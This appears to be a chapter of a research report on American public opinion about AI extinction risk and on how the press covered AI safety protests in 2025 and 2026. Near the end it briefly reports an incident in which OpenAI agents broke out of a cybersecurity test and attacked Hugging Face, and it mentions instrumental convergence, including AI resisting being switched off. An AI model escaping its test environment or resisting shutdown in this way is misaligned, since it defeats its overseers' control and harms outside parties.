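Polls from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict critics of AI protest, who often assume that the public knows very little about the danger. Ruthenis, for example, thought most people had no opinion yet on whether AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when Gallup asked Americans that same month to name the country's most important problem, only 1% gave an answer about technology.

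### Why 73% and 1% can both be right

Quinnipiac described the danger that future AI systems might threaten humanity and asked people how much it concerned them. Respondents could answer "somewhat" without ranking AI above any other issue or expecting the threat to come true.

Gallup doesn't give people a list of problems to choose from, so they have to think of AI themselves. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. People can name more than one problem, but the answers add up to only 133%, so most people named just one. Someone who is very worried about AI may therefore not mention it because they are more worried about the rent.

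The 1% also doesn't show that people haven't heard of the danger. The environment, pollution and climate change together got 1% that month too, and guns got less than half a percent. Gallup's category, "Advancement of computers/technology", also fits AI rather badly. It could include a complaint about smartphones, while Gallup might count an answer about losing a job to AI under unemployment.

Gallup (2026) found no more than 1% in the technology category in any month from November 2025 to May 2026, and the figure was no higher from June to September. A share this small could double without changing the rounded figure.

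The open question isn't the only reason AI ranks low, because it also ranks low when voters choose from a list that includes it. Echelon Insights (2026) gave voters such a list in June 2026. Only 1% chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second, compared with a combined 46% for the cost of living.

Many more people name AI as an important issue when they can choose many issues at once. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) covers an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 35% put AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

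| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% |
| AI was among the most important issues in their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% |
| AI was the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country | Echelon Insights, June | 4% |
| Technology was the country's most important problem | Gallup, September | 1% |

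The polls were taken at different times and questioned different groups, but most of the variation in their results probably comes from how much each question made people choose between AI and other worries. AI's ranking among other issues also varies. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. In Echelon Insights' results, AI ranked ahead of abortion but slightly behind the environment and climate change.

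So AI risk seems to be an issue that people know about but rarely put first. However, none of these four questions measured whether people had heard of the risk before the pollster called. People readily give opinions on unfamiliar subjects, as they did in Braman and colleagues' nanotechnology survey. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, but that may reflect how people behave in polls more than what they know.

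### How much people have heard

Awareness is hard to trace across polls from different years because pollsters keep changing their questions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) puts the share of people concerned about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but the wording was different and some of the earlier polls covered other countries, so the two figures can't show whether concern has grown.

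Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans how much they have heard or read about AI. The share answering "a lot" rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023 and 47% in June 2025. By August 2023, 90% had heard at least a little, so probably few Americans were completely new to AI when the hunger strikes began in 2025.

Concern about AI rose quickly and then levelled off. Pew also asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was still about 50% in June 2025, although many more people had heard a lot about AI by then. Similarly, 53% told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, despite warnings about rogue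 AI agents in between.

But Pew's question is about AI in general. Someone might use a chatbot every day and have a vague idea that machines could turn on us, without having heard why some researchers think this might happen. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after famous scientists signed public warnings in 2023. This is weak evidence, since people who understand a headline don't need to search for it, but it suggests that few went looking for the argument.

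People may also agree with some of protesters' demands before hearing of the protesters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults hold this view, and that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. This option is close to what PauseAI asks for, and 30% is a lot of agreement with a group that most people have probably never heard of.

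Judging by these answers, AI risk seems quite unlike the issue of farmed animals, where people often resist the demand as soon as they understand it. But respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and a pollster who mentioned a drawback of a pause, such as slower medical research, might find less support. Quinnipiac did mention one drawback when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were still in favour.

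### What people already have in mind

The idea that machines might destroy humanity is about as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* In the play, the robots revolt and kill almost everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Matrix*, *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* among the stories that people now use to imagine losing control of AI.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. They pair the hope that AI will give us power over others with the fear that it will turn on us ("uprising"), and the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming useless. They also pair the hope of living much longer with the fear of losing our humanity in the attempt, and the hope that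 machines will satisfy our desires with the fear that they will do so well enough that we stop needing each other. Machine revolt is therefore only one of several stories people may bring to the subject.

Still, when Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019) and asked how they would explain AI to a friend, about a quarter described robots. That was several years before ChatGPT. Someone who now uses a chatbot to write emails has a much less frightening picture of AI alongside the one from films.

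People also know stories about the end of the world that have nothing to do with machines. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of American adults said humanity was living in the end times. Someone who believes this may find talk of extinction natural, or may think that God, not a technology company, will decide whether humanity survives. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that some popular writing about AI repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian prophecy, in which a perfect world replaces a corrupt one and people gain new bodies. These writers were mostly optimists, but warnings about AI can also sound like prophecy.

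There are secular versions as well, such as the fear that the millennium bug would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. People often remember it as a panic over nothing, although so little went wrong largely because programmers had spent years fixing the problem. Someone who sees AI risk as another such panic will be hard to alarm.

The most common worries about AI are more ordinary. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans also grew more concerned about AI's effects on the environment over the past year. 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed building an AI data centre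 in their own community.

A banner that reads "Stop AI" could remind passers-by of any of these things. Some may approve because they are thinking of their electricity bill or their daughter's first job. A movement could use that kind of support, but activists who want to prevent extinction shouldn't assume that everyone who approves has understood their message.

### What a protest does when people already have an image

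In psychology, a schema is a stored pattern of ideas, such as a film plot, that people use to make sense of new information quickly and fill in what is missing. The reader of the report about the blockaded meat plant had no schema for the cause and had to form an idea of it from details about lorries and arrests. A reader who sees that activists fear superintelligent AI already has a schema and can fill in what the journalist leaves out.

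The public formed its first impression of AI risk years ago, from films or jokes about robot overlords, which weakens the argument that protest spoils that impression. A protest is more likely to remind people of the impression than to create it, roughly as Extinction Rebellion's blockades seem to have reminded people of their existing worries about the environment.

But the film gives the public an image of the danger, not of the people who warn about it. Hardly anyone grew up with an idea of what AI safety campaigners are like, so protesters could still shape the public's first impression of the movement. The argument about stigma therefore still applies, but only to the movement's image. That image also matters to officials and scientists, who are likely to care more about whom they might appear to be associated with than about whether voters can picture a robot uprising.

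Cartoonists have mocked the man with a sign saying that the end is near for generations, and someone who stands outside an office with a banner about extinction looks a good deal like him. A climate activist who blocks a road or a nurse on a picket line is less exposed to the comparison. Slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All" probably make the problem worse. I know of no experiment on this, so it remains a guess, but campaigners could test it cheaply by showing people photographs of the same protest with different signs.

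### Easy to picture, easy to dismiss

A familiar plot could make people take the danger more seriously because they can easily imagine it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) tested a similar idea in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, a survey experiment on weapons that choose their own targets, which campaigners call "killer robots". They asked Americans which films about armed machines they had seen and what they thought of such weapons. They also varied whether people had the films in mind before giving their opinion.

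People who had seen more of the frightening films were more opposed to the weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy *Terminator* may differ from other people in many ways. The reminder was tested experimentally, and it mattered mainly for heavy viewers of science fiction, as we would expect if a reminder activates an image people already have. But opposing a weapon that an army might buy is easier than believing that AI could end humanity, so the result may not apply to AI risk.

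The same plot could also make the danger seem silly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, without testing it, that films help people understand a catastrophe but leave them thinking that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains". They discuss a difficult case for this argument, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting opinion and policy. They argue that the film reminded viewers of something real, because they knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. An AI has never destroyed a city, so a protester who warns that one could has only fictional examples.

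In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. If people mostly got their idea of AI from films about machine revolts, we might expect the reverse. Still, a third is a large share for a danger that people supposedly dismiss as science fiction.

The evidence that a film image helps is indirect, and the evidence that it hurts is even weaker. The effect may well depend on what else people have heard. A report that an AI system has broken out of a test could make an old film plot seem like a prediction. Without such a report, a protest with a frightening slogan may just remind people of films.

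### Experiments on messages about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe. They didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, as critics of the extinction argument had feared they would. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

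So a headline can still raise concern about a danger that people know from films. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern just after people read the headlines, using questions that named the risks. We can't tell from their results whether anyone would have mentioned AI to Gallup a month later.

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. Each person therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives, which lets researchers rank all 18.

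Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary describes existential risk as the weakest theme across all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking can't show whether a message works. In an invented example, 5% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 9% after reading about extinction and 12% after reading about jobs. The extinction message nearly doubles the signatures, but it could still rank below the jobs message. Trippenbach and colleagues couldn't measure such a gain because they had no group that read nothing, and they asked people about taking action without observing whether they did. Even the top-ranked message may have little effect. Their focus groups found that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the risk to politics, and often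 see retraining as their own responsibility.

The paper gives three reasons why talk of extinction might put people off: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The first reason relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. That theory has recently come into doubt. In *Many Labs 4*, 21 laboratories repeated one of its best-known experiments and failed to find the effect. The third reason is more plausible because it fits both the ranking and what people say worries them.

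These findings can be reconciled. Headlines about extinction can raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi found, and still be a poor way to get people to write to a politician. The first result is more relevant to whether a protest can make the danger come to mind, although the second matters more to an activist choosing a slogan.

### How earlier exposure can hide an effect

Someone who has already heard a message may not react to hearing it again in an experiment. Researchers call this problem pretreatment, and James Druckman and Thomas Leeper (2012) examined it in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*. It is a particular problem for experiments about AI, because many people have now heard a lot about the subject.

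Suppose a headline about extinction raises concern by 10 points among people who have never come across the idea and by nothing among people who have. If *h* is the share who have already come across it, the average effect in an experiment is

10 × (1 − *h*)

The researcher finds an effect of 8 points if *h* is 20%, but only 2 points if *h* is 80%. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 16 times as many participants, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A smaller study would probably miss it, and the researcher might conclude that the headline doesn't work, when most participants had already felt its effect years before.

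A study can also miss harm that has already happened. If a team showed people an article about a hunger strike in 2026 and found no backlash against AI safety, earlier protests and years of jokes about doomsayers could already have turned people against it. Joly and colleagues may have faced this problem in Germany, where people already knew about the Last Generation's blockades.

The killer robots experiment suggests that earlier exposure doesn't always weaken an effect. A reminder can work best on people who have already seen the films, because others have nothing to be reminded of. Familiarity may weaken a message meant to inform people but strengthen one meant to remind them.

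Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking people what they have heard about AI risk before showing them anything, rather than afterward, as Kestin and Soares did, and then analysing newcomers separately. They can also test a proposal most people haven't heard of. Nearly everyone knows that AI might be dangerous, but probably far fewer could describe a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence or say how anyone would enforce it. Such a treaty is a lesser-known issue within a familiar one, roughly as the North Sea licences were within climate change, so people could learn much more from a protest about it than from one about the danger of AI in general.

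## AI safety protests from 2023 to 2026 and what the coverage stressed

By late 2026, some AI protesters were demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better versions of themselves. Most people had probably never heard of this demand. Raemon (2026) wrote in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* that the protesters wanted the government to ban the practice or AI companies to stop it voluntarily. On 19 November, more than 100 people took that demand to the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as the company sold shares to the public for the first time. Police arrested four people for blocking the doors.

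Like the North Sea licences, the ban was a little-known part of a famous issue, so a lot depended on how well journalists explained it.

### From a few dozen people to about a thousand

The first public protests against catastrophic risks from AI were in 2023, according to *Go Mobilize?*. PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety wanted a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. PauseAI's protests in San Francisco were still drawing only 25 to 40 people when Ruthenis criticized them in 2025. Holly Elmore, quoted in Transformer, explained the low turnout by saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

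Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI doesn't allow. The new group sought a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. UnHerd reports that Stop AI members blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, and that at least two of them faced charges over protests at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. The case made national headlines in November 2025, when an investigator walked on stage at a public event and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to appear at the trial. Stop AI said it would be the first trial where a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction.

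Guido Reichstadter had left Stop AI by then, after internal disputes. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike in a folding chair outside Anthropic's offices. According to the San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

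Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi's request, in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, was more modest. He asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi fainted and stopped after about a week on the advice of two doctors, while Reichstadter went on for 30 days. Neither company responded publicly.

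Larger protests followed in 2026, though several were mainly about other things:

| Date in 2026 | Protest | People and arrests | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | March on Virginia's state capital | 200 | Data centres |
| Late February | March past the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | Up to 500, by the organizers' count | AI in general |
| Early March | Protest outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About three dozen | Military use and surveillance |
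| 11 July | March to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, San Francisco | Hundreds | The race to build more powerful AI |
| 10 August | Occupation of the building housing OpenAI's Washington office | More than 30, with 13 arrests | Jobs, water and money in politics |
| 19 November | Blockade of Anthropic, San Francisco | More than 100, with 4 arrests | Ban on self-improvement |
| 19 November | Blockade of the Nasdaq building, New York | At least 4 arrests | Pensions, an AI bubble and military use |
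| 21 November | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | Moratorium on advanced AI |
| From 23 November | Hunger strike outside Anthropic | 1, with others joining | An end to self-improvement |
| 5 December | March in central London | Hundreds | AI regulation and data centres |

The figures for the last two rallies are less certain than the rest because they come from an article on a small news site, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). A nationwide "Freeze AI Now" protest also took place in October. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers its rally at OpenAI, where activists wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and better regulation from Congress.

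### Safety protests and other protests about AI

The climate group Sunrise Movement organized the August occupation in Washington with QuitGPT, a group opposed to AI. It was not a safety protest, though it is easy to mistake for one because the target was OpenAI. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, describes student activists unfurling a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and holding the lobby for two hours. One of the organizers talked about jobs, drinking water and elections, but not extinction.

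On the day of the blockade at Anthropic, another group tried to block the Nasdaq's building in Times Square. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* that the group's organizers worried workers' pension funds would lose money if an AI bubble burst. Protesters there also objected to the use of Anthropic's technology in war and surveillance. Police made at least 21 arrests across the two November blockades and the Washington occupation, but only four were at a protest mainly about AI safety. If a newspaper reports only that police arrested "anti-AI protesters", readers can't tell which cause the protesters supported.

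Journalists don't always distinguish between the causes either. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) introduced both the San Francisco and New York protests as "over AI risk", though the New York organizers were talking about pensions. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* grouped the march on Virginia's capital, the march past DeepMind and the protest over military AI into one wave of "anti-AI demonstrations".

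The protesters have also blurred the difference. David Krueger, a computer science professor who fears that AI will kill everyone, spoke at the March protest over OpenAI's Pentagon contract and told Platformer he wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition". He spoke again outside Anthropic in November. By early 2026 Stop AI's organizers were also saying that scepticism about AI could include concerns about job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons as well as extinction.

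Platformer's reporter doubted that the people at the March protest had enough in common to form a coalition. Most of those the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal Claude users. A retired teacher among them pointed to a sign with a picture of a humanoid robot and said he increasingly feared "stuff like this". He thought the picture was a real photograph, but it was an AI-generated joke showing Altman and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with the Terminator. Film images of AI evidently affect some protesters as well as onlookers.

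A broad coalition can bring out more people, but it makes the effects of safety protests harder to measure. If concern about AI rose after the August occupation, pollsters would need to ask whether people were worried about extinction or about their water supply.

### How much attention did the protests get?

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how much attention AI safety protests attract. Berglund and colleagues counted newspaper articles about Just Stop Oil month by month, but there is no comparable published count for PauseAI or Stop AI. It also seems that nobody has checked whether searches about AI risk rise after a protest.

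Researchers could count AI protests in the United States using data from the Crowd Counting Consortium, a Harvard research project that has recorded the country's protests since 2017 and lets anyone download the results. To measure coverage, they could search for the names of protest groups in GDELT, a database of news from around the world. Allaham and colleagues used it to collect their articles on AI risks, with keywords partly drawn from *New York Times* stories. Researchers could then compare the number of articles naming these groups with the total number about AI, which has grown for many reasons besides the protests.

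*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracks the monthly number of anti-AI posts online and lists events, such as ChatGPT's release, alongside the changes. It also reports a search for posts about 46 tools and actions. These include technical resistance, such as traps for the programs that collect web pages to train AI, and have little to do with blockades. Even if posts rose in the month of a protest, the news that provoked the protest might have caused the rise.

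Without proper counts, the reports give only a rough idea of who the coverage reached. UnHerd names Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the 2025 hunger strikes. In November 2026, local radio, television and news sites covered the blockade of Anthropic, and technology sites covered the hunger strike that began four days later. People who read about technology or live in San Francisco have probably heard more about AI than most. Just Stop Oil reached sports fans by interrupting Wimbledon, but AI protesters usually stand outside the companies they oppose. That location makes their actions easier to understand, but it may mean fewer people new to the issue hear about them.

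Counting articles can also exaggerate how many journalists took an interest. Tom's Hardware, Gizmodo and TechSpot all covered the new hunger strike at about the same time, but Gizmodo credited Tom's Hardware with spotting it. Two of the three headlines put the strike on its third day, although by Gizmodo's count it was entering its fifth. The three articles may therefore all stem from one reporter's discovery.

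The contrast between the two biggest safety protests that November resembles the one between Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion in April 2023. PauseAI's rally on 21 November was about ten times the size of the blockade two days earlier, but it seems to have got much less coverage. That fits the claim that journalists prefer disruption to large crowds. However, Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, so reporters had reason to be interested in its headquarters on the day of the blockade anyway, and the timing may have drawn more coverage than the disruption did.

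### One blockade in five headlines

For second-level agenda-setting, what matters is which attributes the coverage stressed. Reports of the 19 November blockade led with different ones.

The local site Mission Local put the arrests in its headline, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). The public broadcaster KQED also led with the arrests, as did Focal News in *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). The television station KTVU instead began with the company in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026), as did EconoTimes in *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026).

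| Report | What the headline leads with | Reason for the protest in the headline | Subheading or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pho | Arrests | None | Anthropic's own warnings of catastrophe |
| KQED | Arrests | None | AI risk |
| Focal News | Arrests | Only "anti-AI" | Arrests, the proposed ban and existential risk |
| Katsuyama | The company | None | Researchers and local people protesting |
| EconoTimes | The company | Human control of AI | Size of the crowd and the money raised |

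None of the five headlines mentioned extinction or self-improving AI, though three of the reports brought up the danger in the next line or two. Someone who read only KQED's headline would have learned that police had arrested four people outside an AI company, which is little better than what readers of the meat plant story learned.

These reports are too few to generalize from. They aren't a random sample, and even if they were, the share of all headlines leading with arrests could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

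Journalists may have mentioned the danger so early because Anthropic had already done so. Pho reports that the company warned in its paperwork for the share sale that advanced AI systems could act on their own and "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The article opens by describing the protesters as reminding the public of that warning. KQED also mentioned that one protester, Jacob Coxon, had been a researcher at Anthropic, and KTVU's summary put "AI researchers" before "community members".

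The coverage did convey that some experts share the protesters' fear, partly because experts were in the crowd. Samin had doubted that a hunger strike could convey that. Most little-known movements can't count on the same advantages, and a meat company, for example, is unlikely to tell investors that its farms are cruel.

The coverage conveyed the proposed ban less clearly. Both articles mentioned it, but Pho's gave readers a better idea of the reason, describing self-improvement as speeding progress toward an uncontrollable superintelligence. KQED described it more neutrally as AI designing and building its own successor, and listed fears of a financial bubble among the protesters' other concerns.

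### How reports of hunger strikes compare

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November, and a second person had joined by the next day. Wes Davis (2026) reported in Gizmodo's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender wanted the company to stop working on self-improving AI, stop developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic didn't immediately reply to Gizmodo's questions.

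The danger of AI featured more in headlines about the hunger strike than in those about the blockade. Gizmodo's headline mentioned self-improving AI. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, also mentioned it and reported Callender's threat to fast for more than 40 days. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) quoted the warning "AI might kill everyone", which Callender wanted Anthropic to put on its products.

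One likely reason is that there were no arrests to report. Callender had also published eight conditions and promised to end the hunger strike if any one of them was met, which gave reporters something definite to write about. Activists planning a blockade could also publish conditions for ending it.

But these were technology sites, whose readers might be expected to care about self-improving AI, and most of the blockade reports came from local news. Two articles by the same reporter make a fairer comparison. Pho (2026) covered Callender's tenth day without food in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, a Mission Local article with a headline about whether the AI safety movement was ready for "drastic measures". One of Pho's headlines was about arrests and the other was about tactics, and neither stated the danger. The type of outlet may affect which attributes the coverage stresses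 at least as much as the type of protest does.

News coverage can also garble a demand. Callender wanted Anthropic's warning to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as computing power and protection from being switched off. Gizmodo described it as the idea that AI can achieve its goals in unexpected ways, which leaves out why anyone would find it frightening. Gizmodo also called self-improvement "theoretical", but then reported that Anthropic had told investors its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against self-improvement.

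Some descriptions of the 2025 hunger strikes overstated the strikers' demands, and others understated them. The San Francisco Standard's headline said the strikers were calling for "an end to AI", although Trazzi had asked DeepMind only for a conditional promise about its most advanced models. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which catalogues campaigns against AI projects, reported that Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to pause work on AGI until safety measures and regulation were in place, but he had demanded that the company stop immediately.

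A fairly sympathetic article can have a mocking headline. ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes a story from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets" in its headline, matching the cartoon image of a man with a sign about the end of the world. Yet the article pointed out that leaders of technology companies, including Hassabis, had also warned about powerful AI. People who read only the headline would see the stigmatizing label and miss those warnings.

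Some coverage attacked the movement's sincerity. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), an article on a conservative American site, covered protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue, and put "protests" in quotation marks in its summary. Leicht had warned that an organized movement could make real public concern look manufactured, the word Eastman used in the headline. This is only one hostile site, though, and its readers may already have been suspicious.

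Protesters have more control over what appears in photographs. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) covered the July march mainly in pictures, and the marchers' large banners read "Stop the AI race" and "AI is not inevitable". A reader who skipped the text could still see what the marchers wanted. Callender's sign, with its call for Anthropic to stop doing a "really stupid idea", was harder to follow because the joke works only for people who already know the term recursive self-improvement, which has the same initials.

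### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a possible threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. The lockdown followed a dispute inside the group. Its new leader wanted to talk less about extinction, arguing that people "shut down" when they get too scared. UnHerd reports that the co-founder, apparently frustrated by this change, walked out of a planning meeting and later hit the leader several times. By the leader's account, the co-founder also said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

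He later apologized, but the group expelled him. He then disappeared, and a member of Stop AI called the police to warn that he might be a danger to people working at AI companies. Members said they didn't know of any specific threat.

Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI added that it had no connection with the man or his group. Remmelt, an adviser to Stop AI, thought activists' own statements were part of the problem, and urged them to stop claiming that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Stop AI held its last public event of the year, a vigil, at San Francisco City Hall instead of at an AI company. Members also prayed there for the safety of the companies' employees.

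Someone attacked Altman's house with a firebomb on 10 April 2026. About an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reports that the suspect had a manifesto warning of human extinction. Two days later police arrested two people after someone fired a gun near the house, but it wasn't clear whether the shooting was related to Altman.

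These events affected how journalists wrote about people who had nothing to do with them. Transformer's article on whether AI safety should become a mass movement opened with the lockdown at OpenAI. Fortune ran Nolan's article under a headline about anti-AI sentiment "starting to turn violent", with a photograph of an AI protest. Nolan was more careful in the article itself, noting that some people online blamed "AI doomers" but that anger about AI had spread far beyond them, to people worried about jobs, electricity bills and war. Anyone who saw only the headline and photograph could easily have connected the protesters with the firebomb.

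News reports also named PauseAI, although it had condemned the attack. But none of the five headlines about the blockade seven months later mentioned the attack, so local journalists, at least, don't seem to have treated violence as the main fact about AI protesters. Nobody has measured whether the public still associated the protesters with the attack.

Given Chamberlain and Madsen's findings on violence, reactions to the firebomb are not good evidence about sit-ins or hunger strikes. But the attack complicates later research, because some people who read about a peaceful blockade after April 2026 will already associate AI protesters with violence.

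### What an experiment would need

No experiment appears to have tested how the public reacts to AI protests. *Go Mobilize?* said in 2023 that nobody had done significant research on whether such protests work, and that still seems to be true. The previous section's experiments on messages about extinction didn't involve protesters.

Researchers could use the five reports of the 19 November blockade in an experiment. Some participants could read a report that leads with arrests, and others a report that leads with human control of AI. Both describe the same event, so any difference in reactions would come from the coverage, not the tactic. Another group could read about the hunger strike, and a control group could read nothing.

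Another group should read about Anthropic's warning to investors without any mention of protesters. Otherwise, the researchers might attribute the warning's effect to the blockade.

Such a study would need to be large if its main aim was to measure support. If half the public already favoured a ban on self-improvement, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group, or 22,000 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3 percentage points. That is about the change Vandeweerdt found for environmental policies. A study of what people learn could be much smaller. About 200 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who can explain what the protesters want to ban.

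## Do incidents and insiders' warnings raise attention to AI risk more than protest does?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts had more than 100 million views within days. No AI safety protest, including the November blockade of Anthropic that Coxon joined, seems to have come close to that.

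Episodes like this suggest a third view, that defenders and critics of disruption both exaggerate its importance. On this view, shocking events and trusted insiders determine when the public pays attention to an issue, and protest makes little difference, or matters only afterward, when activists can use that attention. Some of the earlier cases fit. AIDS became a major news story in America when Rock Hudson fell ill, well before ACT UP existed, and Europeans turned against GM crops in the years after the mad cow scandal. Extinction Rebellion's 2019 blockades fit less well, because the share of Britons naming the environment as a top issue rose by about ten points with no disaster to explain it.

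### Why a warning is an awkward focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a problem usually needs a push before officials notice it. The push could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea so that researchers could test it. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials also learn of it at about the same time, which leaves officials little chance to play it down first.

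In *After Disaster*, Birkland applied Kingdon's idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, only some of which changed the political agenda. Birkland (2018) later argued that Kingdon's original version was too broad.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 fits the definition fairly well. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that more capable agents could do worse. But the victim was a company most people had probably never heard of, and nobody was hurt.

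Coxon's resignation fits the idea of a focusing event less well. It was sudden, and everyone heard about it at once, but it harmed nobody and produced no striking images. People can see the danger in an oil spill, but they had to decide whether to believe Coxon's warning. Insiders had also issued several similar warnings before. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, does label the resignation "an incident or hazard". Kingdon's version of the idea could include it too, as a symbol. But if we stretch the idea this far, we can recognize a focusing event only by the attention it got, and the theory no longer explains that attention.

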